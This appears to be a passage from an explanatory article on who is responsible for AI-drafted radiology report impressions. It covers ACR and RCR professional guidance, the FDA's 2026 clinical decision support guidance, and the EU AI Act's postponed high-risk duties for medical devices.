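Professional bodies in the United States and Britain say that the radiologist who signs the report remains responsible for it. In its earlier draft, the ACR stated that practices and the doctors who use AI "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for the care they provide. The Royal College of Radiologists (RCR) wrote in a consultation draft on AI and reporting that radiologists will keep medicolegal responsibility for interpreting images, whether or not they used AI.

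A radiologist therefore can't excuse a missed cancer by saying the draft omitted it. The ACR's wording also makes the practice responsible, which is fair, because the practice chooses the software and decides how much time radiologists have to check its output.

These statements are professional guidance, not law. The ACR says that its practice parameters do not set a legal standard of care. It also lists unclear malpractice liability among the concerns about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products. How a court would divide blame among a radiologist, a hospital and a vendor is unsettled, particularly if a software fault changed the text.

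### The rules in the United States

The FDA issued its current guidance on software that supports clinical decisions on January 29, 2026. This nonbinding guidance includes an example that closely matches impression drafting. In the example, software analyses a radiologist's findings and proposes a summary for the report, which can include a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines. A health professional then reviews, revises and finalises the summary.

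FDA intends to exercise "enforcement discretion" for such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This means FDA does not plan to enforce the requirements for medical devices, including review before sale. Enforcement discretion is not approval, and FDA does not check the accuracy of the drafts.

The discretion does not cover software that also analyses the scan to produce findings or measurements, which remains under FDA oversight as a device. Two companies, Aidoc and Cognita, are developing tools that read chest X-rays and draft reports. Healthcare Dive reports that both have received FDA's breakthrough device designation, though this does not permit them to sell the tools.

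It is unclear whether FDA regulates some text-only tools as devices. To be exempt, software must let the doctor independently review the basis for its recommendations, and FDA does not consider software intended for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet this condition. For example, it treats software that uses a radiologist's findings to decide whether a stroke patient needs a transfer as a regulated device. None of its examples covers an ordinary impression for an emergency scan, such as the invented patient's CT.

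FDA still oversees software that bases a diagnostic recommendation on information no one can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources". A fine-tuned model may recommend a follow-up scan because the department's radiologists usually recommended one in past reports, without reference to any guideline. FDA has not said in its guidance whether past reports count as an accepted source.

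The ACR's earlier draft recommended additional local oversight, such as more monitoring after deployment and extra legal review, for AI that the FDA does not regulate, including LLMs.

### The rules in Europe

In the European Union, the AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI systems to the existing rules for medical devices. According to guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), an AI device generally counts as high-risk if an independent assessor, called a notified body, must be involved. This includes devices in class IIa and above, but not most devices in the lowest class or devices that qualify as made by a hospital for its own use.

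It is unsettled whether software that drafts impressions from text is a medical device. A vendor could argue that the software only condenses what the radiologist has already written. That argument is weaker if the draft adds a diagnosis or advice, because EU device law generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. A hospital that runs an open model with its own prompt, as in Bonn, may also count as having made a device for its own use.

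The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. As the law firm Cooley explains, it postponed the duties for AI in medical devices and other regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The duties for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education apply earlier, from December 2, 2027.

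The amendment also narrows the term "safety component" to exclude AI that only assists the user or makes a service more efficient. This could help the maker of a drafting feature inside a larger product, but not if the drafting software is itself a device. A lawyer told RAPS that such a device is high-risk whenever it needs a notified body.

The rules may change again before 2028. The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026. It has also proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). A hospital should ask the vendor to state in writing the product's intended use, whether it is a medical device and, if so, its class.

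The RCR's *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging* gives British hospitals guidance on monitoring AI after deployment, but it covers imaging-based AI, not text-only productivity tools. In September 2026, an independent commission recommended continuous monitoring of healthcare AI in real use (RCR, 2026), but this is not yet a legal requirement.
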